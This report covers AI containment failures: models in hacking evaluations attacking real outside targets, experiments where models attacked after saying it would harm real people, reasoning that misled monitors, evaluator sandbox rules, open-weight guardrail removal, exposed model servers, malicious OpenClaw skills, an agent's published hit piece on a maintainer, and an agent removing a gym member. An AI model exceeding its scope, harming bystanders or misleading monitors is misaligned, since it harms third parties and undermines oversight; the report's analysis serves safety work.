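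Two outside commentators took a similar view of AISI's incident. Willison found it "entirely unsurprising" that agents with open internet access and no hacking filters attacked real targets. The security writer Bruce Schneier read the prompt AISI had published and concluded in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* that the models had found loopholes rather than broken any rules, like a genie granting a carelessly worded wish.

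Schneier is right that the prompt didn't forbid what the agents did. It identified the target networks and ruled out several systems, but it didn't specify what the agents could use the internet for. Still, someone hired to test a company's security wouldn't need to be told not to deceive strangers, and AISI had assumed that models with alignment training wouldn't either.

Some of AISI's prompts also contained a mistake that made the challenge look impossible to solve within its intended scope. Hard or impossible tasks seem to make agents more likely to try forbidden solutions, as they did at OpenAI. But this can't be the whole explanation, because in some of AISI's runs the agent targeted outsiders even though it had everything it needed to solve the challenge properly.

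By September, Anthropic had changed its mind and said it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. It now saw two kinds of misalignment in the incidents: biased reasoning, in which a model reads the evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness in pursuit of a task.

The change rested on experiments in which Anthropic restarted models from particular points in the records, altered the evidence and watched whether they acted differently. Making it clearer that the internet was real had little effect on Mythos 5, which stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of the model, shown the same evidence without the preceding work, were much more likely to recognise a real system. It seems that Mythos 5 could interpret the evidence correctly but did so less often while working on the task.

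These experiments also cast doubt on the most hopeful part of the July report. Anthropic had pointed out that its newest model, an internal research model, stopped by itself when it realised that its target was real. When Anthropic restarted it, the model kept attacking most of the time, so the earlier stop may have been luck. Opus 4.7, which had looked worst in July, became much less likely to attack when clues suggested that nobody had authorised the attack.

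*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar investigation by AISI. On long tasks, software periodically replaces the record of a model's earlier work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let the model continue, with a simulator in place of the internet, and separately asked it about the maintainer.

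After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. When it resumed the task, it still attacked in every run the researchers observed, even with all 16 additions. After they added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in three of 25 runs, which is consistent with a true rate from about 3% to 31%.

Mythos 5 was an extreme case, but five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. But when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what models said and what they did was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, didn't attack at all, though the researchers think this may be partly because it more often suspected it was in an alignment test.

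That suspicion is a problem for all such experiments, because the internet in them really was simulated, and a model that says so before attacking is correct. Järviniemi and colleagues left GPT-6 Astra out of this experiment because it recognised the simulation too often. In Anthropic's re-creation of a hacking test with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, against about 30% for Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated. The results still matter, because Mythos 5 had already said that real people were simulated.

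The Irregular incidents allow a rough comparison of models outside simulations, because the same mistake gave several of them internet access. By the developers' accounts, Gemini stopped in all three of its break-ins after recognising a real company, while Opus 4.7 continued in all four of its runs. The tasks differed, so this isn't a controlled experiment, but it suggests that the models' behaviour affected the extent of the damage. The setup determined whether they could reach anyone at all. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) sensibly concludes that operators need test environments that prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

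A model's biased reasoning can also mislead monitors that read it. When Anthropic tried new monitors of this kind on its past incidents, it found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to conclude that nothing real was at stake. Anthropic's new live monitors reliably caught the behaviour. The hacking filters on Claude Fable 5, the public version, would also have caught it reliably, but evaluators switch those filters off.

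### What METR was asked to review

Anthropic and AISI asked METR for an outside opinion. Anthropic's agreement covers all four Irregular incidents and runs for an initial eight weeks, with an option to extend. It lets METR see records from before and after the incidents and question employees, who may share confidential information. OpenAI allowed the reviewers of its July breach a narrower scope. AISI also agreed to share its records with METR. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) analyzes the same records.

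In a separate METR review that appeared on October 20, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed part of a company report from August. They relied entirely on the internal version of that report and called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it, but it removed nothing. A review based only on the company's report can test the company's arguments but can't uncover an incident the company missed, such as the one from January.

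### Anthropic's rules for outside evaluators

On August 31, Anthropic published practices for organisations that test its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards. It had asked every such organisation to adopt them. Anthropic says it follows them too, and that outside hacking tests have resumed under them.

By default, a hacking test must now run in a hardened sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model. The evaluator must verify this before every evaluation. Checking whether a supposedly isolated machine can open a public website takes seconds, and would have exposed the fault at Irregular before any model ran. If a test needs the internet, Anthropic and the evaluator must first determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a run that exceeds its permitted limits.

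Evaluators should also have the model look for weaknesses in its own sandbox before the real test starts. This is risky, so it has to happen offline, under close human supervision and ideally inside a second sandbox, and evaluators must instruct the model to stop and report if it gets out. They also have to confirm that the challenge is solvable.

Every prompt must state which targets and actions are allowed, and must phrase limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if somebody has left a connection open, while the second sentence would be false. That sentence was false at Irregular, and it gave the models a reason to distrust the evidence that they were online.

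Finally, a monitor that has been given the scope of the test must follow the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic in real time. If the model goes out of scope, the monitor must alert a person and end the test.

Most of these rules cost little to follow, and it's a little surprising that they weren't already in force. Live monitoring is expensive, especially for a small evaluator. Anthropic has considerable power to enforce the rules, because it hosts the models and can withdraw access from anyone who ignores them. But the evaluators are there to judge Anthropic, and needing its agreement before running a realistic test online makes them a bit less independent. After July, though, it would be hard to argue for leaving that decision to the evaluator alone.

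OpenAI promised to review how it agrees with outside testers on scope, internet access and stopping conditions. Irregular began writing a paper on how to run hacking tests securely. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access for each evaluation instead of allowing it by default.

### Large developers and smaller testers

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta have far more money and staff than the organisations that test their models. Those resources didn't help much in these cases, because the models were working in an outside evaluator's environment at the riskiest moment. This arrangement is hard to avoid for a company that wants independent testing, and it is becoming more common. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, and mentions early talks with several other organisations, including Hugging Face. Each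 evaluator that builds its own test environment adds another place where someone can leave a connection open.

AISI also noticed its problem much sooner than the developers did. It took up to three days, while Anthropic took about three months to notice its April incident and seven to notice the January one. AISI's task was somewhat easier, because it had 122 runs to watch, all on its own network, whereas Anthropic had to find a handful of bad runs among more than 141,000 in an environment that belonged to another company. But Irregular, which controlled that environment, didn't notice either. AISI, by contrast, had an alarm for unusual outgoing data and staff who acted on it within minutes.

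This is better evidence that alarms help contain AI systems than that being small does. AISI is a government institute with a security team, so its record is little evidence of how an individual would do. Someone who gives an agent open internet access and hacking tools at home has roughly the set-up that AISI used in July, but usually nobody is watching the outgoing traffic.

A large developer has a clearer advantage once it knows what to look for. Anthropic searched 481 million records for further incidents, about 12,000 times as many as AISI had scanned by early August. Few smaller organisations have the computing power and stored logs for a search on that scale. But the search came too late to help the companies that Claude had broken into. The quickest responses in these cases came from PyPI's automatic checks, a software maintainer and a stranger who didn't trust a piece of code, none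 of them controlled by an AI developer.

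## Released and leaked model weights

In the tests at Irregular and AISI, the models ran on servers that developers controlled, so someone could still stop a run or withdraw access. Nobody can do that with a model whose weights are public. Small operators mostly get such models by downloading weights that a developer chose to publish. Weights can also be leaked or stolen, and a company can train its own model to imitate a rival's without obtaining the rival's weights.

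### The LLaMA leak

In February 2023 Meta released a language model called LLaMA to researchers only, approving them case by case. About a week later, somebody posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board. Copies spread quickly through file-sharing networks, CyberScoop reported, and someone proposed adding a download link to Meta's research page on GitHub.

Meta had given the approved researchers the weights themselves, so any one of them could have made the model public. Meta couldn't cut off the people who downloaded it, whereas Anthropic could cut off the strangers who got into Claude Mythos Preview.

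That June, two US senators wrote to Meta's chief executive about the leak. *Hawley and Blumenthal Demand Answers from Meta* (2023), published by Josh Hawley's Senate office, quotes their complaint that LLaMA was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world, without monitoring or oversight". In the letter, which the office also published, they asked how Meta had assessed the risks, including fraud, malware and harassment. By then Meta could do nothing about the leaked model, though it could still change its policy for future ones.

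After the leak, Meta still published the weights of Llama 2 in July 2023, but it kept those of Muse Spark private in April 2026, according to data from the research group Epoch AI. The early models were weak compared with recent ones. On an index in the same data that combines many benchmarks, the largest Llama 2 model scores about 113, the March 2023 version of GPT-4 about 126, and Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from April 2026, about 152. The LLaMA leak is therefore good evidence of how fast copies spread, but not of how much harm a leaked model could do today.

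### Publication and imitation

The public can now get strong models without a leak, because some developers publish them. *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* reports that Z.ai, a Beijing company, published GLM-5.2 in June 2026 under a licence that allows commercial use. Moonshot AI, also in Beijing, published Kimi K3.1 Pro in November, and Amazon published Ergo on December 1.

Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It takes far more computing power than a hobbyist has, so it matters to small operators mainly when a company does it and then publishes the resulting model. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, was much weaker at hacking than the best American models. One possible reason is that the public versions of those models block many hacking requests, which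 would leave a company copying them with fewer examples to train on. If so, a developer's filters hinder companies that copy its models as well as criminals who use them.

### How far behind open-weight models are

The best estimates put open-weight models three to eight months behind the leading closed ones. They differ partly because researchers define "behind" differently.

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months between January 1 and May 28, 2026. For each day in that period, it took the best open model and counted back to the last date when the best closed model was not significantly better. The average gap rose to six months when Epoch required the open model to score higher than the closed one, rather than be statistically hard to tell apart from it. Epoch's earlier study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found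 an average gap of three months, so open models don't seem to have been catching up in general ability.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, used a simpler method, counting the days since a publicly available closed model first matched the open model's score. On December 3, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind, and Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. Kimi K3.1 Pro had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and the gap grows by a day every day until someone publishes a better open model.

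Two government bodies have run their own tests. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April (Digital Watch, *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*) and later published its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Britain's AISI concentrates on hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it gave models 70 short tasks and had them attack simulated networks. Its follow-up, *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), used three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a separate hacking index from Epoch AI to assess GLM-5.3.

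| Source | Ability | Open-weight model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, January to May | General | The best available each day | 4, or 6 on the stricter rule |
| CAISI, in Digital Watch | General | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 |
| CAISI, July | General | GLM-5.2 | About 6 |
| Raschka, December | General | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 3 |
| AISI, July | Hacking | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
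| Barry, October | Hacking | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 |
| AISI, December | Hacking | Kimi K3.1 Pro | About 5 |

The shortest estimates of how far open-weight models lag are probably too short. Epoch AI warns that these models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder at raising scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models?* found a gap of eight to ten months on eight private benchmarks but only four to six months on nine public ones. Z.ai rated GLM-5.2 above Claude Opus 4.7 at coding, while CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test that CAISI had kept private.

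The estimated gaps in hacking ability have narrowed since 2025, when AISI measured them at six to ten months. AISI considers its results from simulated networks weaker evidence than those from its short tasks, because it has fewer networks than tasks. Also, a model that stalls partway through an attack may have the hacking skill for the next step but be unable to sustain a long plan.

For someone with bad intentions, the practical gap may be smaller than any of these figures. CAISI tested the capabilities of closed American models with their outer filters off, but the public gets those models with the filters on. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but never refused in ten exploit-development tasks. Someone whom Anthropic or OpenAI wouldn't approve for hacking work may therefore get more help from an open-weight model, even one that is months behind.

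### How much time a developer's restraint buys

AISI describes the gap as preparation time, during which defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar abilities become available without the same safeguards. Anthropic began restricting Mythos 5 in June 2026. By November, anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, which performed about as well on AISI's three new networks, although neither model completed AISI's hardest one. Even if Anthropic had contained Mythos 5 perfectly, it could have kept hacking ability of that level from the public for only about five months.

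These gaps are measured from a closed model's release, so a developer can gain more time by keeping the model secret before then. Anthropic's staff had access to Mythos Preview for six weeks before the company announced it. But outside defenders can't use a model until they receive it, so the extra time helps them only if the developer finds and reports flaws itself.

Five months is enough to find many flaws, as Anthropic's partners did, but repairs take longer to reach everyone. Attackers can also use a published repair to locate the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, researchers used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for six Firefox releases, at roughly $1,000 each, from security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet shipped to users. A head start therefore protects software that updates quickly much more than it protects a hospital's old equipment.

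The level of danger can also change while the gap stays steady. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) described a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the best American models, and finished the whole attack once in ten attempts. The network had no active defenders, so these results are little evidence of a threat to a well-guarded company, but they do suggest a threat to small, weakly defended ones. Kimi K3 achieved the most serious kind of exploit in none of 41 tasks, while the strongest models averaged 20. K3.1 Pro, which matched Mythos 5, came out about three months later.

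### Hardware and money

The strongest open-weight models are too big for a home computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the learned numbers that make up its weights, according to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026). Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the newer version as Kimi K3 with substantially more post-training (training after the initial stage), so its size is about the same.

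At one byte per parameter, the weights take up 2.8 terabytes. An Nvidia H200, a chip for data centres, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so holding the model would take 20 of them. Compressing the weights to half a byte per parameter, which is common, would reduce that to ten. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour per chip, 20 chips cost $60 an hour, or about $1,400 a day. Many hobbyists could afford to run the model for an afternoon, though few could afford to run it continuously. A small company or criminal group could afford much more.

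Paying a hosting company for each use is far cheaper than renting or buying the hardware. AISI estimated that, at advertised prices, a long simulated attack using 100 million tokens would cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, compared with about $85 for Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. However, the hosting company can keep logs and close accounts, so people who want to avoid this outside control have to rent or buy hardware.

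They can also choose a smaller model. In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough to run on consumer graphics cards match the best models within a year or less. If that still holds, someone with a good gaming computer in December 2026 can run a model roughly as capable as the leading ones of late 2025. The cost of hardware therefore adds some months before an ability reaches ordinary homes, but doesn't keep it out of them.

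### Safeguards that users can remove

Published weights don't include the filters, monitoring and account bans that protect a closed model. The main safeguard left is the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and AISI notes that people with the weights can often easily reverse it. CAISI concludes that users who host an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, even if those safeguards resist trick prompts well.

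Most users don't need the skill to remove a model's guardrails, because they can download a version that someone else has already modified. Even if very few people can remove a safeguard, it gives little protection once one of them uploads the result. The Centre for Future Generations reports that Hugging Face hosts thousands of open-weight models whose guardrails were deliberately removed. Such models had almost no guardrails left in a pilot test by Tech Against Terrorism, according to West Point's Combating Terrorism Center.

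Researchers have tried to make safeguards that survive retraining. Papers often report that these safeguards last for thousands or tens of thousands of training steps, but *TamperBench* (2026) cites independent testing in which the best lasted only several hundred. Part of the problem is the lack of a common test, so *TamperBench* provides one and applies it to 21 open-weight models with nine kinds of tampering. Developers are also at a disadvantage because they must finish a safeguard before releasing the weights and can't repair it on other people's copies, while an attacker can keep working on a private copy indefinitely.

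Leaving dangerous abilities out of the model may work better. Moonshot removed hacking-related data from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro while trying to preserve its general coding skills. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026) reports that the model scored 81.0% on the company's own hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without the changes. It failed twice as often as the unfiltered version, but it still did better than its predecessor and matched Mythos 5 in AISI's tests. Skills that help with ordinary programming also help with hacking, which limits how much a developer can remove without making the model less useful.

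Moonshot said it aims not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This commitment still allows it to publish models that are a few months behind the frontier. It also becomes weaker each time a closed developer releases a stronger hacking model, because Moonshot can then publish stronger models too.

A developer can also delay publishing a model's weights. In August 2026, Z.ai let only selected security partners use GLM-5.3, in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Abdullahi's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* reports that Z.ai held back the weights to finish its safety work. By mid-October, Epoch AI was ranking GLM-5.3 as the top open-weight model for hacking, so the delay gave defenders about two months at most. Anthropic took a similar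 approach with Mythos, but it still holds the weights.

Governments may limit the publication of model weights more than companies do. In October, China proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools that find software flaws. If the final rules cover published weights, they could considerably slow the spread of hacking ability, since the strongest open-weight models are Chinese.

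### The arguments for and against open weights

Open weights let outsiders examine a model without asking its developer. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and tested it on cloud servers it controlled. The reviewers of OpenAI's July breach, by contrast, couldn't run the main model involved. AISI uses open-weight models for safety research that requires access to the weights. A closed developer could give researchers similar access but could later withdraw it.

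Defenders use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July breach, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, says systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Moonshot argues that open weights help organisations secure old software that gets little attention. An organisation can also run an open-weight model on its own machines, without sharing its private code with an outside supplier.

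In the same article, Papadatos calls Delangue's claim overstated, arguing that a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week but a hospital can't change its defences that fast. This difference seriously weakens the defensive argument, because giving both sides the same tool helps the faster side first. Attackers are already using such tools. In August, Axios reported that researchers at the security company Dream had found open-source AI agents involved in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

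The argument about concentrated power is harder to answer. The US government's June order to Anthropic would not have cut off people running their own copies of an open-weight model. For a country without a frontier developer, open weights may be the only way to have advanced AI that no foreign company or government can withdraw. AISI makes a milder version of this point. It lists as one benefit of open weights that providers can't change or retire a model people depend on.

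Open weights spread this power less evenly than supporters sometimes suggest. Only people with access to data-centre chips can run the largest models, and only a few companies can afford to train them. Those companies can stop releasing weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark. Users would keep the models they already had, but these would fall further behind newer ones each month.

Papadatos objects specifically to publishing dangerous capabilities, and Moonshot partly accepts that objection by filtering. Many benefits of publishing, including private hosting and much safety research, don't require a model that can break into a corporate network. The case for publishing a model is therefore strong if it lacks such abilities and much weaker if it has them. But models have tended to get better at hacking as they have become more useful in general.

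Even if one developer withholds its model weights, another may publish a dangerous model. According to IISD, the panel behind the 2026 international safety report calls for better safeguards, but also for protecting critical infrastructure and preparing institutions for new threats. Those preparations would help whether a dangerous model reached the public by publication, leak or theft.

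## Individuals and small groups running their own models and agents

Once people have downloaded a model, containing it is up to them, and nobody keeps a register of how well they do it. Researchers have mostly measured what they can see from outside, such as servers that anyone on the internet can reach and incidents that became public because an agent upset someone.

### Model servers open to strangers

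Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models on your own computer. It has no login, but by default it accepts requests only from the machine it runs on. An owner can change one setting to reach the model from elsewhere, but if nothing else protects the server, anyone on the internet can then use it too.

*Silent Brothers*, published in January 2026 by SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, describes a 293-day search for such servers. SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet for publicly reachable services, and they found 175,108 Ollama servers in 130 countries. That total includes every server that responded even once. About 36% were observed only once, and a persistent core of 23,000 produced most of the activity.

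Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports a much smaller number from a one-day snapshot in September 2025, which found Ollama on 21,100 machines. The researchers then removed machines offering more than 45 different services, because these looked like decoys that security researchers set up to attract attackers. That left about 10,600. Censys sent each of them two harmless questions, and only about 1,500 answered either one. Some of the others may have been too slow to reply, so strangers could probably have used somewhere between 1,500 and 10,600 machines that day. The 23,000 persistent servers in the longer search may also include decoys, since a decoy stays online for as long as its owner wants attackers to find it.

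Two other searches used different methods. Hou, Han and colleagues (2025) looked for 15 programs that serve language models, not just Ollama, in *Unveiling the Landscape of LLM Deployment in the Wild*. The insecurestack blogger queried Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, in April 2026 for *EU's exposed AI infrastructure*.

| Source | Period | What it counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
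| Hou and colleagues | Published May 2025 | Public services from 15 programs | 320,102 |
| Censys | One day in September 2025 | Ollama machines, without likely decoys | About 10,600 |
| SentinelLABS | 293 days | Ollama machines seen at least once | 175,108 |
| insecurestack | April 2026 | Ollama machines listed by Shodan | Over 25,000 |

The April count was 22 times the 1,139 servers that the security team Cisco Talos had found with the same Shodan query in September 2025. insecurestack accepts that Shodan had become better at recognising Ollama but doubts that this explains the whole increase. Better recognition probably explains most of it. Censys found at least nine times as many servers as Talos did that September, so Shodan was evidently missing the great majority. The number of exposed servers may well have grown since, but by far less than 22-fold.

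Scans also reveal little about who runs a server. SentinelLABS placed 32% of the servers it found with the largest cloud companies and another 32% on telecom and home networks, and couldn't classify 16% to 19%, depending on the method. A rented cloud server might belong to a hobbyist or a bank. insecurestack likewise says that, among the 7,600 servers in the European Union, outsiders can't tell a student's project from a business that handles customer data. These figures therefore cover people and organisations that host their own models, only some of which are small operators in the sense used here.

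Just over 48% of the servers in the SentinelLABS data advertised support for tool use, which SentinelLABS treats as the most serious risk. A stranger who reaches a model with working tools might be able to read the owner's files or act through the owner's accounts. But a server can advertise tool support even if its owner hasn't connected any tools, so the share of servers through which a stranger could do such things is probably well below half.

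Most of this evidence shows exposure rather than harm. An open server lets strangers run a model at the owner's expense, without the account checks or abuse monitoring of a commercial service. If the server is on a home connection, its traffic looks as if it came from an ordinary household. SentinelLABS also found at least 201 servers, about one in 870, with standard instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training, though its method could detect only instructions that the server revealed.

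An owner can fix the problem in minutes by restoring the original setting or adding a login. Noticing it is harder, because the model works just as well for its owner while strangers are using it.

### OpenClaw

OpenClaw, the agent that worked out its operator's name in AISI's sandbox, began in November 2025 as a weekend project. *ASTELD* (2026) traces it to Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer who wanted to control his computer by messaging it from his phone. The agent connects a language model to the owner's files, programs and messaging apps. When it became famous at the end of January 2026, it was gaining over 17,000 stars a day on GitHub, where users star projects they like.

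Owners can connect OpenClaw to a model on their own machine or to a hosted one such as Claude. With a hosted model, the developer secures the weights and can refuse requests, but the owner decides what the agent may access. Someone with no security training can therefore become responsible for the actions of a model much more capable than any that would run on a home computer.

Like Ollama, OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the machine it runs on, and its documentation recommends an encrypted connection for remote access. Many owners put it directly on the internet anyway. Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* reports 21,639 installations visible from the internet on January 31, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Although visible, most still required an access token.

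The security company SecurityScorecard counted 40,214 exposed OpenClaw instances, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*. The company linked 549 of them to earlier breaches and 1,493 to known vulnerabilities, and classed 63% of all the installations it observed as vulnerable. The 1,493 are under 4% of the total, so the 63% must reflect a much broader definition of vulnerability.

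It is hard to tell whether owners then became more careful. CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026), from a small security blog, compares SecurityScorecard's February peak of 135,000 with 63,070 in Censys data on March 31 and concludes that exposure fell by about 53%. But the two counts come from different companies. Censys's own count nearly tripled between January 31 and March 31, although its two searches weren't identical either. CyberDesserts more convincingly points out that closing the connection removes an agent from the scan without changing what the agent is allowed to do.

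The software itself had many flaws. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between January 31 and April 15, though the total partly reflects how many people were looking, since 73 came from one coordinated audit. By September the software was more secure. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026) reports that the security firm Trail of Bits found 24 flaws, none of them critical, and that the project fixed all those it could act on. OpenAI supported the audit through its Patch the Planet programme, so a frontier developer helped make small operators' agents safer.

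Owners still have to switch the protections on. OpenClaw 2.0, released in August, included a new sandbox for untrusted code, but ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026) reports that it was off by default. The same update made installation quicker by postponing complicated settings. Quicker installation brings in more users, but these new users are the least likely to go back and find the sandbox.

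### Harmful add-ons

Owners extend OpenClaw with "skills", packages of instructions for doing a particular job, which people share on a marketplace called ClawHub. In late January the security company Koi began checking the marketplace and found that 341 of 2,857 skills (about 12%) were malicious. It later raised the count to 824 as the marketplace grew, according to *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026).

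By February 5, a second team, Antiy CERT, had attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve publisher accounts, one of which had posted 677. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), publishing a skill required only a text file and an account more than a week old. The skills stole saved passwords, keys to AI services and data from cryptocurrency wallets, and their publishers inflated download counts and ratings to make them look popular.

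*MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and found that 86% disguised the attack as software that the user or agent had to install first. Most were familiar kinds of malware in a new setting. Very few accounts were responsible, so a marketplace that verified its publishers could probably have stopped much of this.

Koi, an outside company, discovered the campaign and disclosed it on February 1. Its audit doesn't show how many owners installed a malicious skill. Removing a skill from the marketplace also doesn't recover the passwords already stolen. Small operators are mostly independent of each other, but thousands of them relied on the same source of add-ons, much as four large developers relied on Irregular.

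### The attack on a software maintainer

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. Daring Fireball's *An OpenClaw AI Agent Wrote and Published a Hit Piece* (2026) quotes him explaining that AI agents were sending in so much poor code that the project had begun to require a human who could show that they understood each change. In February 2026 he rejected a change from an OpenClaw agent that used the name MJ Rathbun. The agent researched him, wrote a 1,100-word attack on his character and published it on its blog.

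The owner later came forward anonymously. *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, on Shambaugh's website, The Shamblog, reproduces the owner's statement. The owner described the agent as a kind of social experiment in whether it could contribute to scientific software. They had told it to find bugs, propose fixes and blog frequently, and typically answered its messages in five to ten words. When it reported a comment from a maintainer, they usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". They said they had neither ordered the attack nor read it before the agent published it.

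The agent ran in a sandboxed virtual machine with its own accounts. This was careful by hobbyist standards and isolated the agent better than a plain container would have. But the owner had designed the setup to keep their own personal data from leaking. The setup did nothing to protect other people, because the agent blogged as part of its job and could publish anything.

The agent's personality file may also have contributed. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and included an instruction not to back down. OpenClaw lets an agent edit this file, and the owner didn't know when some of the more combative lines were added. An owner who doesn't check such a file may not know what instructions the agent is following.

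Some people suspected that a human was behind the attack. Shambaugh puts the chance that the agent acted without direction at 75%, that the owner ordered or approved the attack at 20%, and that a person wrote it or prompted it by hand at 5%. Records on The Shamblog show that the attack appeared eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity. This is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out an instruction from the owner. It is also unclear whether the agent went against the owner's wishes, since the owner had told it to decide for itself.

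Shambaugh noticed the attack almost at once and published a reply the same day. The owner learned of the criticism from the agent's messages and told it to "act more professional". The agent posted an apology but left the attack up and kept submitting code to other projects. The owner left it running for six days after the attack. Shambaugh then asked for a shutdown, and the owner deleted the virtual machine and the server it ran on, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026).

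Stopping the agent was easy, but the owner didn't do it for nearly a week. OpenAI's on-call staff made a similar mistake when they let the June 27 run continue. A company can at least write a rule about who must stop a run, and other employees can ask why nobody followed it. Shambaugh could only appeal in public to an owner he couldn't identify.

Deleting the machine probably also destroyed the best evidence of what had happened. The only independent record is the agent's activity on GitHub. The owner had switched the agent between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it did.

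### The gym waiting list

The owner noticed much sooner in an Australian case. Andrew, who works for an AI company, asked OpenClaw, running on Claude, to book him into a popular morning gym class. The agent found a flaw in the booking software and reserved classes months earlier than the gym allowed. Sharma (2026) reports the case in *AI agent hacks gym booking system while trying to get its user*, drawing on an investigation by the broadcaster ABC.

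Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class and asked the agent whether it could move him up. It removed the member who was first. 凤凰网's *澳大利亚出现首例自主网络攻击事件，AI智能体越权破解健身房系统* (2026) reports that Andrew was shocked and told the agent to put the member back, but it said it couldn't. He then had it write to the software's supplier about the flaw.

The press called this Australia's first known autonomous cyberattack. Only one person lost a place on a waiting list, but it was still a clear failure of containment. Andrew had asked for a better place in the queue. He hadn't asked the agent to remove anyone, and it couldn't undo the removal. He caught it quickly because he was in the middle of a conversation with the agent. If he had set it to check for places every night, he might never have known about the member it removed.

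The security company Aikido built an imitation of the booking system to see how often this would happen. Claude Opus 4.6, running in OpenClaw, got around the booking limit in nine of ten runs and cancelled another member's booking in two, according to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026). Two in ten is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%, so the test doesn't show how common such cancellations are. It does suggest that what Andrew's agent did wasn't a one-off. The model still had its developer's safety training, so the owner of such an agent can't count on that training to keep it within bounds.

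Small operators probably cause less harm per failure largely because they ask their agents to do less. Andrew's agent and OpenAI's agents both got around an obstacle to their task at someone else's expense, but Andrew only wanted to go to the gym, while OpenAI had given its agents hacking problems.

### Careful owners and weaker models

Researchers and journalists mostly find failures, so the cases they report make small operators look worse than they are. A scan can't detect someone who leaves Ollama on its default setting or keeps the computer offline. Without knowing how many such people there are, nobody can turn the number of exposed servers into a failure rate. If 100,000 people ran Ollama, 10,600 exposed servers would mean that about one in nine had opened it to the internet, but if a million did, it would be about one in 94.

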